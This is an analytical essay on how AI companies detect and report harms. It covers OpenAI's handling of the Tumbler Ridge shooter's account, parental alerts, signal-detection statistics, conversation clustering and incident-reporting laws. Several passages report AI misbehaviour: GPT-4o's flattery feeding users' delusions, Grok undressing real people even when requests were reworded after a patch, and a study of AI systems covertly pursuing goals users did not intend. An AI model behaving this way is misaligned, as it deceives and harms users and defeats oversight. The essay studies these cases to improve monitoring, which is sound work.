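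OpenAI says that under its revised criteria it would refer the June 2025 account to the police. It is unclear when the criteria changed, but O'Leary wrote that work with outside experts on refining them had begun "several months ago", which seems to place at least part of the change before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned, which might have included this one. Reviewing a few months of old cases would have been a modest job compared with reviewing the new ones.

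In a letter dated 23 April, Altman apologized to the town for not alerting the police. According to The Next Web, he made no specific policy commitments in the letter and did not acknowledge that employees had recommended a report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient".

### From 15 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

The only available figure for OpenAI's earlier referrals is between 15 and 30 a year, from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Staff at a meeting reportedly pushed to alert the authorities more often, while the company's lawyers argued for protecting users' privacy. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

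At that pace OpenAI would make over 800 referrals a year, 27 to 53 times the earlier number. ChatGPT's growth explains very little of this increase, since its weekly users rose by only about a quarter between October 2025 and September 2026, from 800 million to a billion. Looser criteria are the most likely explanation, though better detection may have contributed and the two figures may not count the same things. Neither figure is comparable to those in OpenAI's report on government requests for user data, which covers cases where the authorities approached the company. That report counts 309 requests from July to December 2025, ten of them emergencies.

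To judge the June decision fairly, we need to know how many other accounts looked just as alarming, and the new figure helps us estimate that. If the revised criteria cover the Tumbler Ridge account and produce a little over 200 referrals a quarter, then probably no more than a few hundred accounts a quarter looked as bad or worse to reviewers. This estimate is rough, because some dangerous accounts go undetected and OpenAI may have changed its criteria again since February. Even so, reporting this account probably would not have meant reporting thousands of others.

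OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news stories in support. According to Rijo, one is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter it was reporting on.

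The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was asking for help with a plan or the chatbot was drawing him into a story. OpenAI's disclosure may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail for nearly eight weeks.

OpenAI has promised a report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Rijo notes that the company will decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

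### The case against calling the police sooner

Privacy is the most obvious objection. In August 2025, two months after OpenAI had decided not to report Van Rootselaar, it disclosed in a blog post that it scanned conversations and might pass threats against other people to the police. Many users were furious, Al-Sibai reported for Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Six months later, there was anger that OpenAI had not reported Van Rootselaar. The August reaction was partly reasonable, because if people with violent thoughts stop confiding in the chatbot, it can't encourage them to get help and OpenAI can't see the warning signs.

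A police visit can also do harm. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person. The concern is real, though it is also convenient for OpenAI. Armed officers at the door can frighten someone in a mental health crisis into doing something dangerous.

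Reviewers will also mistake fiction and angry venting for plans. Attackers are so rare that a lower threshold for reporting would mostly add reports about harmless people.

The weakest objection at present is that the police could not handle the number of reports. Two hundred referrals a quarter is about two a day worldwide, while OpenAI sends about 700 reports of suspected child exploitation a day to one American clearing house. The objection would become serious if OpenAI passed on its raw flags, but hardly anyone is proposing that.

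These arguments support caution about sending police to someone's home, but they are much less persuasive as arguments for doing nothing beyond a ban. If OpenAI only bans a user, the user learns that the company has noticed them, the company can no longer see what they write, and nobody who could help is informed. In this case, the ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT.

### Steps short of the police

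A second opinion is the simplest step, but its value depends on who can decide to escalate a case. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, each recognise 70% of dangerous cases and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless ones. If either can escalate a case alone, together they catch 91% of the dangerous cases and wrongly escalate about 10% of the harmless ones. If both must agree, they catch only 49% of the dangerous cases but escalate almost none of the harmless ones. The Journal reported that about a dozen people had discussed Van Rootselaar's account, so OpenAI had enough readers, but the worried ones had no way to get an independent decision when their leaders disagreed.

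Outside specialists in threat assessment could provide one. They gather what a person's family, school and local police know, and try to arrange help or supervision before anyone considers an arrest. The mental health and behavioural experts who now advise OpenAI should help it interpret chats, but an expert who sees only the chats would not know that the police once took guns from the house. Someone has to be able to ask the police about a person without triggering a raid. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which could serve this purpose, though she described them as a way to deliver referrals faster.

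Linking accounts is less intrusive. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. If someone banned for violent content comes back and writes more of it, that is a second signal, and a good system would send the new account to a reviewer with the old file attached. Some of these people will just be annoyed customers who want to use the chatbot again, which is a reason to read the new chats before doing anything else.

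In October 2026 OpenAI also announced automated measures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. ChatGPT will also tell all users less about past mass attacks. These steps take little effort and reveal nothing to outsiders, but they leave the person alone with the same thoughts and free to use another chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs it will act on.

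Contacting the family may be the most humane option when the user is young. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to notify when they may need support, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to name one. Telling the family is not always safe either. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother.

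### How parental alerts performed in tests

Parental alerts began in September 2025 as part of ChatGPT's parental controls, three months too late to cover the Tumbler Ridge account. The fullest published test of the alerts concerns teenagers who may harm themselves, so it is indirect evidence about threats to others. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total.

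To test ChatGPT's parent alerts, testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that the conversations lasted from 15 minutes to an hour and that in one, a tester wrote about needing to make a plan to end her life. Across its broader testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) counts two, presumably for a smaller part of the testing, and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

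With only 13 accounts tested, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no alerts even if they worked on one new account in five. A single technical cause could also have blocked all of them. After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the testers saw failures well after that period. The institute takes money from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says that it alone controls its research.

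The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, the aim may be to limit false alarms, since a single dark remark is weak evidence of a crisis. But this approach would miss a teenager who reveals a crisis for the first time, and a parent who has switched on the alerts will probably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

The alerts also depend on OpenAI knowing that a user is a teenager. Over a week, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They hinted at their age by mentioning middle-school homework and eventually said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version.

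Making the alerts more sensitive would also have drawbacks. Canca, a researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News, doubted that any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. Her colleague Schoene said that most language models are poor at detecting risk beyond a limited set of keywords. Schoene's criticism only partly explains the institute's results, because the testers' messages were explicit enough for a keyword filter to catch.

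### A duty to warn

American courts have long imposed something like a duty to warn on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The state later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

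A chatbot company is only partly comparable to a therapist. A therapist has met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read messages from people they don't know. But OpenAI did have trained people assess whether this user might hurt others, which is closer to a therapist's assessment than to how a phone company handles calls. American law generally allows, but does not require, online services to give police the contents of messages in a life-threatening emergency.

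Canada had no law in April 2026 requiring AI companies to report threats, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI's changes were voluntary. In February, Eby had asked the federal government for rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and he called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" to the people affected, The Logic reported. Solomon, the AI minister, said the promises did not go far enough. A federal task force was reviewing how AI companies report threats and expected to make preliminary recommendations by the summer.

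Courts may define a duty before legislators do. In March 2026 the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered a severe brain injury in the shooting, sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. By September, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI leaving mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the provincial government has since sued too.

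OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss the suits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The argument is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT's answers helped the shooter, since courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what readers do. It is weaker against a claim that OpenAI should have warned someone because, unlike a typical publisher, OpenAI had staff who read the shooter's violent writing, discussed calling the police and decided against it.

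In addition to the private lawsuits, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, where the gunman had allegedly taken advice from ChatGPT. In June 2026, the state's attorney general sued the company over two shootings. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

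Any legal duty to report would need its own threshold. If legislators punished only missed warnings, companies would protect themselves by reporting almost every user who alarmed them, much as they already do with suspected child abuse material. Copying California's rule for therapists would avoid this excessive reporting, but that rule applies only when there is an identifiable victim. Unless it turns out that the user named a victim in the chats, the rule would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

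## Monitoring designs that would raise weak signals sooner

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge the Tumbler Ridge account on its own, because other people's chats could not show what that user would do. Product flaws are easier to judge because many people run into the same one, and reports that prove little individually can be convincing together. Drug regulators and epidemiologists have combined reports this way for decades. Most of their methods need only simple arithmetic, and a developer could apply them to complaints and logs it already holds.

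### Comparing complaints about new and old versions

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, but they often don't know how many people took each drug, so they can't calculate how common a side effect is. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked with Britain's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions and compared reports with other reports instead. Statisticians call this disproportionality analysis. For a chatbot, the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, could compare complaints about a new version with complaints about older ones:

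PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Here a is the number of complaints about the new version that mention a particular problem, and b is the number that do not. The corresponding numbers for the older versions are c and d.

If 40 of 10,000 complaints about a new version mention distress, compared with 60 of 60,000 about older versions, the shares are 0.4% and 0.1%, and the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. Someone looking only at raw counts would see fewer distress complaints about the new version than about the older ones.

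*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug safety researchers, gives the usual criteria for an alarm: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the problem were equally common in both groups of complaints. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20. The chi-square in this example is about 52, but the alarm would have gone off much earlier, because four reports of distress among the first 1,000 complaints would give a chi-square of about 5.8.

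The best evidence on how much time statistical signal detection saves is a test on old reports, described in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) paper *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 important reactions to the official information on a set of drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would have flagged 217 of them (54%) before the regulators noticed, on average 2.45 years earlier. It flagged 79 later than the regulators and missed 109 (27%) during the study period. Staff would have had to assess 1,561 alarms, or about seven for each reaction caught early. EMA concluded that the method should supplement the established ones, not replace them.

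Seven assessments for each early catch is far better than the 1,100 flags per real case in the earlier violence illustration. But the test covered only reactions that regulators eventually recognised, and there seems to be no published equivalent for chatbots. Drug databases also use standard terms for reactions, whereas a developer would first have to sort its complaints into categories and would make some errors in doing so.

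A PRR of 4 does not mean that the new version is four times as dangerous, because the ratio doesn't account for how many people used each version. Publicity can raise the ratio by prompting people to report one kind of problem (stimulated reporting), and duplicate reports raise it too. Other complaints can also hide a real problem (masking). If a price rise brought in another 30,000 complaints about the new version, the same 40 reports of distress would make up only 0.1% of the total and the PRR would fall to 1. The ratio would also stay near 1 if the older versions had the same fault. For the same reason, an A/B test could not easily have revealed the flattery that GPT-4o's March and April versions shared.

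One way to deal with publicity is to check whether an alarm lasts. *Quarterly persistence as a signal prioritization framework in FAERS*, a study of American drug reports, ranks alarms by whether they recur from one quarter to the next. This would help a developer sort complaints about tone, but it is too slow for a serious harm, because people would remain exposed while the developer waited another quarter to confirm the problem.

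### Adding up small increases

The PRR compares groups of complaints, while a cumulative sum follows one kind of report over time. It adds up small increases that would look unremarkable in any single week:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Each week, the developer adds the number of new reports, x, to the running total S and subtracts an allowance, k. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not cancel out a later increase. When S rises above a chosen threshold, the alarm goes off.

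Suppose a category normally gets two reports a week, and the developer sets k at 3 and the threshold at 5.

| Week | Reports | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 3 | 6 (alarm) |

None of these weeks looks extreme. If reports arrive at random at an average of two a week, six or more will arrive in about one week out of 60.

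The allowance, k, depends on how large an increase the developer wants to detect. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave*, a study of the 2009 swine flu outbreak, uses the formula k = (μd − μa) ÷ (ln μd − ln μa), where μa is the acceptable rate and μd is the rate to detect. For a rise from two reports a week to four, k is 2.9, which rounds to 3. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, a study of data from Washington, D.C., warns that if k is too small, the method reacts to every fluctuation.

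Even a well-chosen allowance produces false alarms. Epidemiologists call the average time between them the average run length, and *Surveillance of Community Outbreaks of Respiratory Tract Infections Based on House-Call Visits* explains that they use it to choose k and the threshold. With the settings above, an unchanged category produces a false alarm about once every 410 weeks, or eight years. A developer watching 1,000 such categories would get about 2.4 false alarms a week.

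If each false alarm took an analyst half a day to check, the checking would take a little over a day a week, which a large company can easily staff. Dividing the categories further quickly adds false alarms. Tracking each category separately in 20 languages would produce about 49 a week, assuming the same baseline in each language. A setting that is sensible for one category can also produce too many false alarms when applied to many. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a system for tracking animal health, tuned to give one false alarm every 52 weeks. Across 1,000 categories, the same setting would give about 19 a week.

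Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about ten times rarer. But if the true rate doubled to four reports a week, the alarm would take about nine weeks to go off instead of six. For severe harms, the lower threshold is better, since the extra false alarms take only analysts' time.

A developer can also correct for the number of comparisons it makes. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a Japanese study of antibiotics, adds a statistical test to the usual PRR criteria to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With the added test, a weak but real signal may no longer qualify. This kind of correction also doesn't help if the baseline is changing. A chatbot that doubles its users will probably get about twice as many reports of everything, and a cumulative sum that isn't adjusted for this growth will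 set off alarms in every category at once.

### Finding categories nobody listed

A company can count reports only if someone has defined a category for them, and OpenAI had none for the emails from delighted users that reached Altman in March 2025. Language models can now suggest categories by reading large numbers of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. One model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these lists to group the summaries. Another model then names and describes each group for analysts to browse.

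In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff also used Clio to look for problems they had not predicted after Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer.

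Clio can also reveal gaps in existing monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues compared its assessments with those of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, described as unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

The 94% figure applies only to topics. Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the original tests did not validate questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which a developer would need to ask about a chatbot that encourages delusions. The system's descriptions also tend to overstate harm, and may describe simple agreement with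 a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data can produce different groups, so a group's size is a poor measure of whether a problem is growing. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the groups to understand what each category contains.

Grouping also works badly for rare cases. If 0.07% of conversations showed a user losing touch with reality, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 70. Clio might split these among mathematics, physics and religion, and the pattern would disappear. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

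Privacy limits what such a system can do. In research, Clio drops groups with too few users, and a model removes descriptions that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. For safety work, Anthropic turns off some of these protections so that a few authorised staff can trace a pattern to particular accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using invented patients and a local copy of the system, that an outsider could extract private medical details. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort, and says outside testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the data it released. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not properly test for this kind of attack.

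Protecting privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody notices because the originals can't be read. This problem matters less for complaints, because people chose to send them to the company.

OpenAI (2025) describes an internal research assistant that combines classifiers with GPT-5 to find themes in the millions of support tickets it gets each year. After GPT-5's launch, product teams had themes from users' feedback within days instead of weeks. OpenAI gives no accuracy figure, but says early results matched manual classifications. Managers came to trust the tool when its findings agreed with what they were already hearing. Such agreement is a poor test of whether the tool can find something nobody has heard of, such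 as the harm Allan Brooks was trying to report.

Outsiders can search public posts without a developer's help. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems that seemed to be covertly pursuing goals their users did not intend. They collected 3.39 million posts over five months. A cheap model narrowed these to 183,420, and a stronger one scored those for credibility. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents. To protect privacy, they removed usernames and used only models that do not keep the text for training.

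The stronger model's scores agreed well with those of two human experts, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70. But the test used only 52 posts, which the researchers chose to include examples of each behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many false cases got through among the 183,420. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold during the study, while the broader set of posts on the subject rose 1.7-fold, so growing discussion alone probably does not explain the increase. The same approach could find public misuse like Grok's, but it would miss most harm in private chats.

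### What public health adds

During an epidemic, officials have to act on case counts that arrive late and depend on how many people get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods developed for that problem to AI incidents, correcting the counts for reporting delay, exposure (how much people use the system) and media attention.

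Each correction can change the conclusion. Suppose a developer has 50 reports of harm that occurred in April and 40 for May, so the problem seems to be shrinking. If only half of May's reports have arrived, the eventual total will be about 80, which looks like a sharp rise. If use of the product also grew by 60%, 80 reports are equivalent to 50 at April's level of use, so the rate of reports hasn't changed. And if news coverage made people twice as likely to report, the comparable number is 25, half of April's.

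The corrected figures then help to place a type of harm in one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion and unmitigated
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning common and persistent with no effective controls
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

A government or company could simply keep watch during the rare phase and start investigating when a harm begins to expand rapidly.

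Abraham and colleagues tested their models on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision and the number of miles driven. They assigned each month to a phase twice, once using the AI Incident Database's news-based records and once using the mandatory reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the models as one source of evidence.

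That conclusion about the models is convincing, at least for sparse news data. The database recorded only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years. The evidence that experts do better is weaker, because it comes from the researchers' own reading of the reports rather than a trial with an independent panel.

Their second case, deepfakes, shows why judgement is hard to avoid. After the corrections, the models showed a lasting increase in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. But the correction for exposure used the number of programmers who had bookmarked deepfake software on GitHub as a rough substitute for the number of people who used it. The six-phase rules classed the later period as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of nothing that had reduced the risk at a structural level.

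A developer is in a much better position than these researchers because it knows how many people use its product and can count failures in its own logs.

### Deciding in advance what an alarm means

Shane Jones's reports at Microsoft did not reach the product's managers, and a better alarm sent through the same channel would not have reached them either. Each alarm needs a named owner who can restrict the feature or take the matter directly to someone who can.

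The owner also needs a deadline, because otherwise a case can stay under review for months. Abraham and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report the most severe incidents to authorities within 24 hours and the mildest within 15 days. A developer could use a similar scale internally for deciding whether to act, and pass any case still undecided at its deadline to someone more senior.

Severity should count for more than the number of reports. Drug safety researchers pay special attention to "designated medical events", which are rare, serious conditions often caused by drugs. A developer could keep a similar list, including sexual images of children, encouragement of suicide, and advice to stop taking psychiatric medication. One credible report of anything on the list would be enough to open an inquiry, even if complaints about tone were far more common. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance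 practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* advises regulators to set objective criteria for further investigation where possible. Setting such criteria in advance makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome signal.

A developer should decide before a launch what would make it withdraw the new version, because afterward staff will have good test results to defend and users who like the product. The rule should also name the version to restore, and someone should test that version for the same fault. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 did not remove the fault that prompted it.

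If complaints alone triggered a rollback, a few hundred people who disliked an update could force one by coordinating their complaints. A sensible rule would therefore have the alarm trigger a test, and roll back the update only if the test confirmed the problem. For an image editor, staff could check whether the tool would undress consenting colleagues in photos. If it did, the owner would switch off the editing of real people that day.

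Retesting after each patch matters just as much, and it must include reworded requests. If a patched model still obeys one rewording in five, about 14 varied attempts should find one that works. The developer should keep those requests and rerun them on every later model and feature, because a new release can undo an old fix.

### Testing the designs on Grok and GPT-4o

The table shows when each design might have raised an alarm in past cases. Testing the designs on past cases favors them, because it is easy to choose the right category once one knows what went wrong.

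| Design | Grok, May 2025 | GPT-4o, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PRR on complaints | possibly in April or May, if victims complained to the company | probably not, since the emails were praise |
| Cumulative sum | probably in April or early May, using logged requests | only after someone had defined the category |
| Grouping conversations | probably in April or early May | possibly in March, once the emails suggested what to ask |
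| Searching public posts | by early May | unlikely |
| Public-health phases from news data | "rare occurrence" at most | probably no alarm |

Grok's public account began editing images around April 2025, and 404 Media reported on 6 May that users were asking it to undress people. These requests were easy to recognise in the logs, and the danger was obvious enough to list in advance. A cumulative sum starting at zero, with k at 3 and a threshold of 5, would have triggered an alarm after nine requests in a single week. Dozens of users were apparently making such requests by early May, so xAI could have been alerted days or perhaps weeks before the article.

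That would have changed little over the next eight months, because xAI already knew about the problem by the end of May, and repeated warnings from safety staff at X did not lead it to stop the undressing.

Retesting would have helped more. xAI could have tried Dubawa's list of other wordings on the patched version in an afternoon, then again on its new image model in July and on the "Edit Image" button before releasing it in December. Even a shut-off rule that took effect only on 30 December would have come just before the worst nine days of the surge.

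An alarm could have helped more with GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not know how many people were in the same state as those who had emailed Altman. It is not clear that any of the designs would have found the problem before the emails arrived. After that, staff knew what to look for and could have used a classifier to search 100,000 recent conversations for ones in which ChatGPT told someone that they had made a historic discovery or had a special mission.

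If 70 of those conversations were real cases, and the classifier caught them all but also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would have flagged about 1,070. Reading a random 100 of these, instead of all of them, would have turned up about six or seven real cases. Flags that are mostly wrong are a poor basis for deciding what to do about any one user, but the sample would have been enough to show that the emails were not isolated. OpenAI could have had this result by April, before Brooks's delusion began.

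The count would have addressed the objection from colleagues that the study of heavy users was too small to justify reminders to take a break. It would not have shown whether ChatGPT had caused the delusions. OpenAI would also still have lacked a less flattering model that was equally good at mathematics and coding, so it would have had to either go back to an older version, which was worse at both, or leave people with the current one while it trained a replacement.

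These rules all depend, too, on leaders who want to follow them. Musk, who responded to the undressing trend with laughing emojis, could have cancelled any shut-off rule xAI had written for itself.

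## Legal deadlines and outside reporting

A chief executive can cancel a company's own shut-off rule but not a deadline set by law. Several such deadlines now apply to AI developers. Most require the developer to report an incident to an authority within days, but the period starts only when the developer learns of it. The main exception is an American law on intimate images, which lets the person in the picture start the period.

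| Rule | What starts the clock | Who must hear | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | developer becomes aware that its model was involved | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, under the code of practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | provider becomes aware of a serious incident | national authority or AI Office | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is in charge | in practice, December 2027 |
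| California, SB 53 | developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | developer has reason to believe there was an incident | new state office | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act | person shown sends a valid request | the platform itself | 48 hours to remove the image | more than $50,000 per violation | May 2026 for platforms |

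### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents under the Act. OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty has covered new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could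 not enforce it for another year.

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but these don't usually include ordinary chatbots. The article officially applies from August 2026. However, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 probably obliges nobody to report.

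The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents". These include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

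New York uses California's definition but allows only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Both states' penalties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

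The state laws may not survive in their current form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California lets developers follow an approved federal reporting standard instead of its own, and New York will too, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*.

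The Take It Down Act, a federal law from May 2025, gives platforms that host users' content 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown, or someone acting for them, asks. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law covers realistic AI-made fakes as well as real photos, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

The White House has mostly relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Under an accord signed in September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported early that month. An auditor could find out whether complaints reach the people who run a product, which would have helped at Microsoft in 2023. But the deadline doesn't cover reporting or fixing harms.

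### Who decides that an incident has happened

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, but the law does not define discovery. A company could argue that it has discovered nothing until a safety team has investigated. OpenAI's support desk, for example, read Allan Brooks's account of his delusion but, according to Steven Adler, did not pass it to Trust & Safety. A developer that does less to look for misuse will also discover less of it, so this kind of deadline does little to encourage monitoring.

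New York's version is stricter. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, a developer's 72 hours begin when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its determination.

The EU code makes it even harder to claim ignorance. Signatories must review press and police reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, which would include articles like the one 404 Media published about Grok in May 2025. They must also tell users and other outsiders how to report a serious incident. Signatories must report an incident themselves even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that their model contributed to it.

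The code is weaker on fixing incidents than on reporting them. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is "resolved", and send a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, even if nobody has tested whether they work. xAI could therefore perhaps have closed its case in May 2025 by blocking a single phrase.

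### The rules applied to Grok and GPT-4o

Neither California's law nor New York's would have required a report about the images in which Grok undressed people or about GPT-4o's flattery. The images did not kill or injure more than 50 people, and the deaths that families blame on ChatGPT were separate events. GPT-4o may also have been trained with too little computing power for the laws to cover it, but OpenAI has not published the amount.

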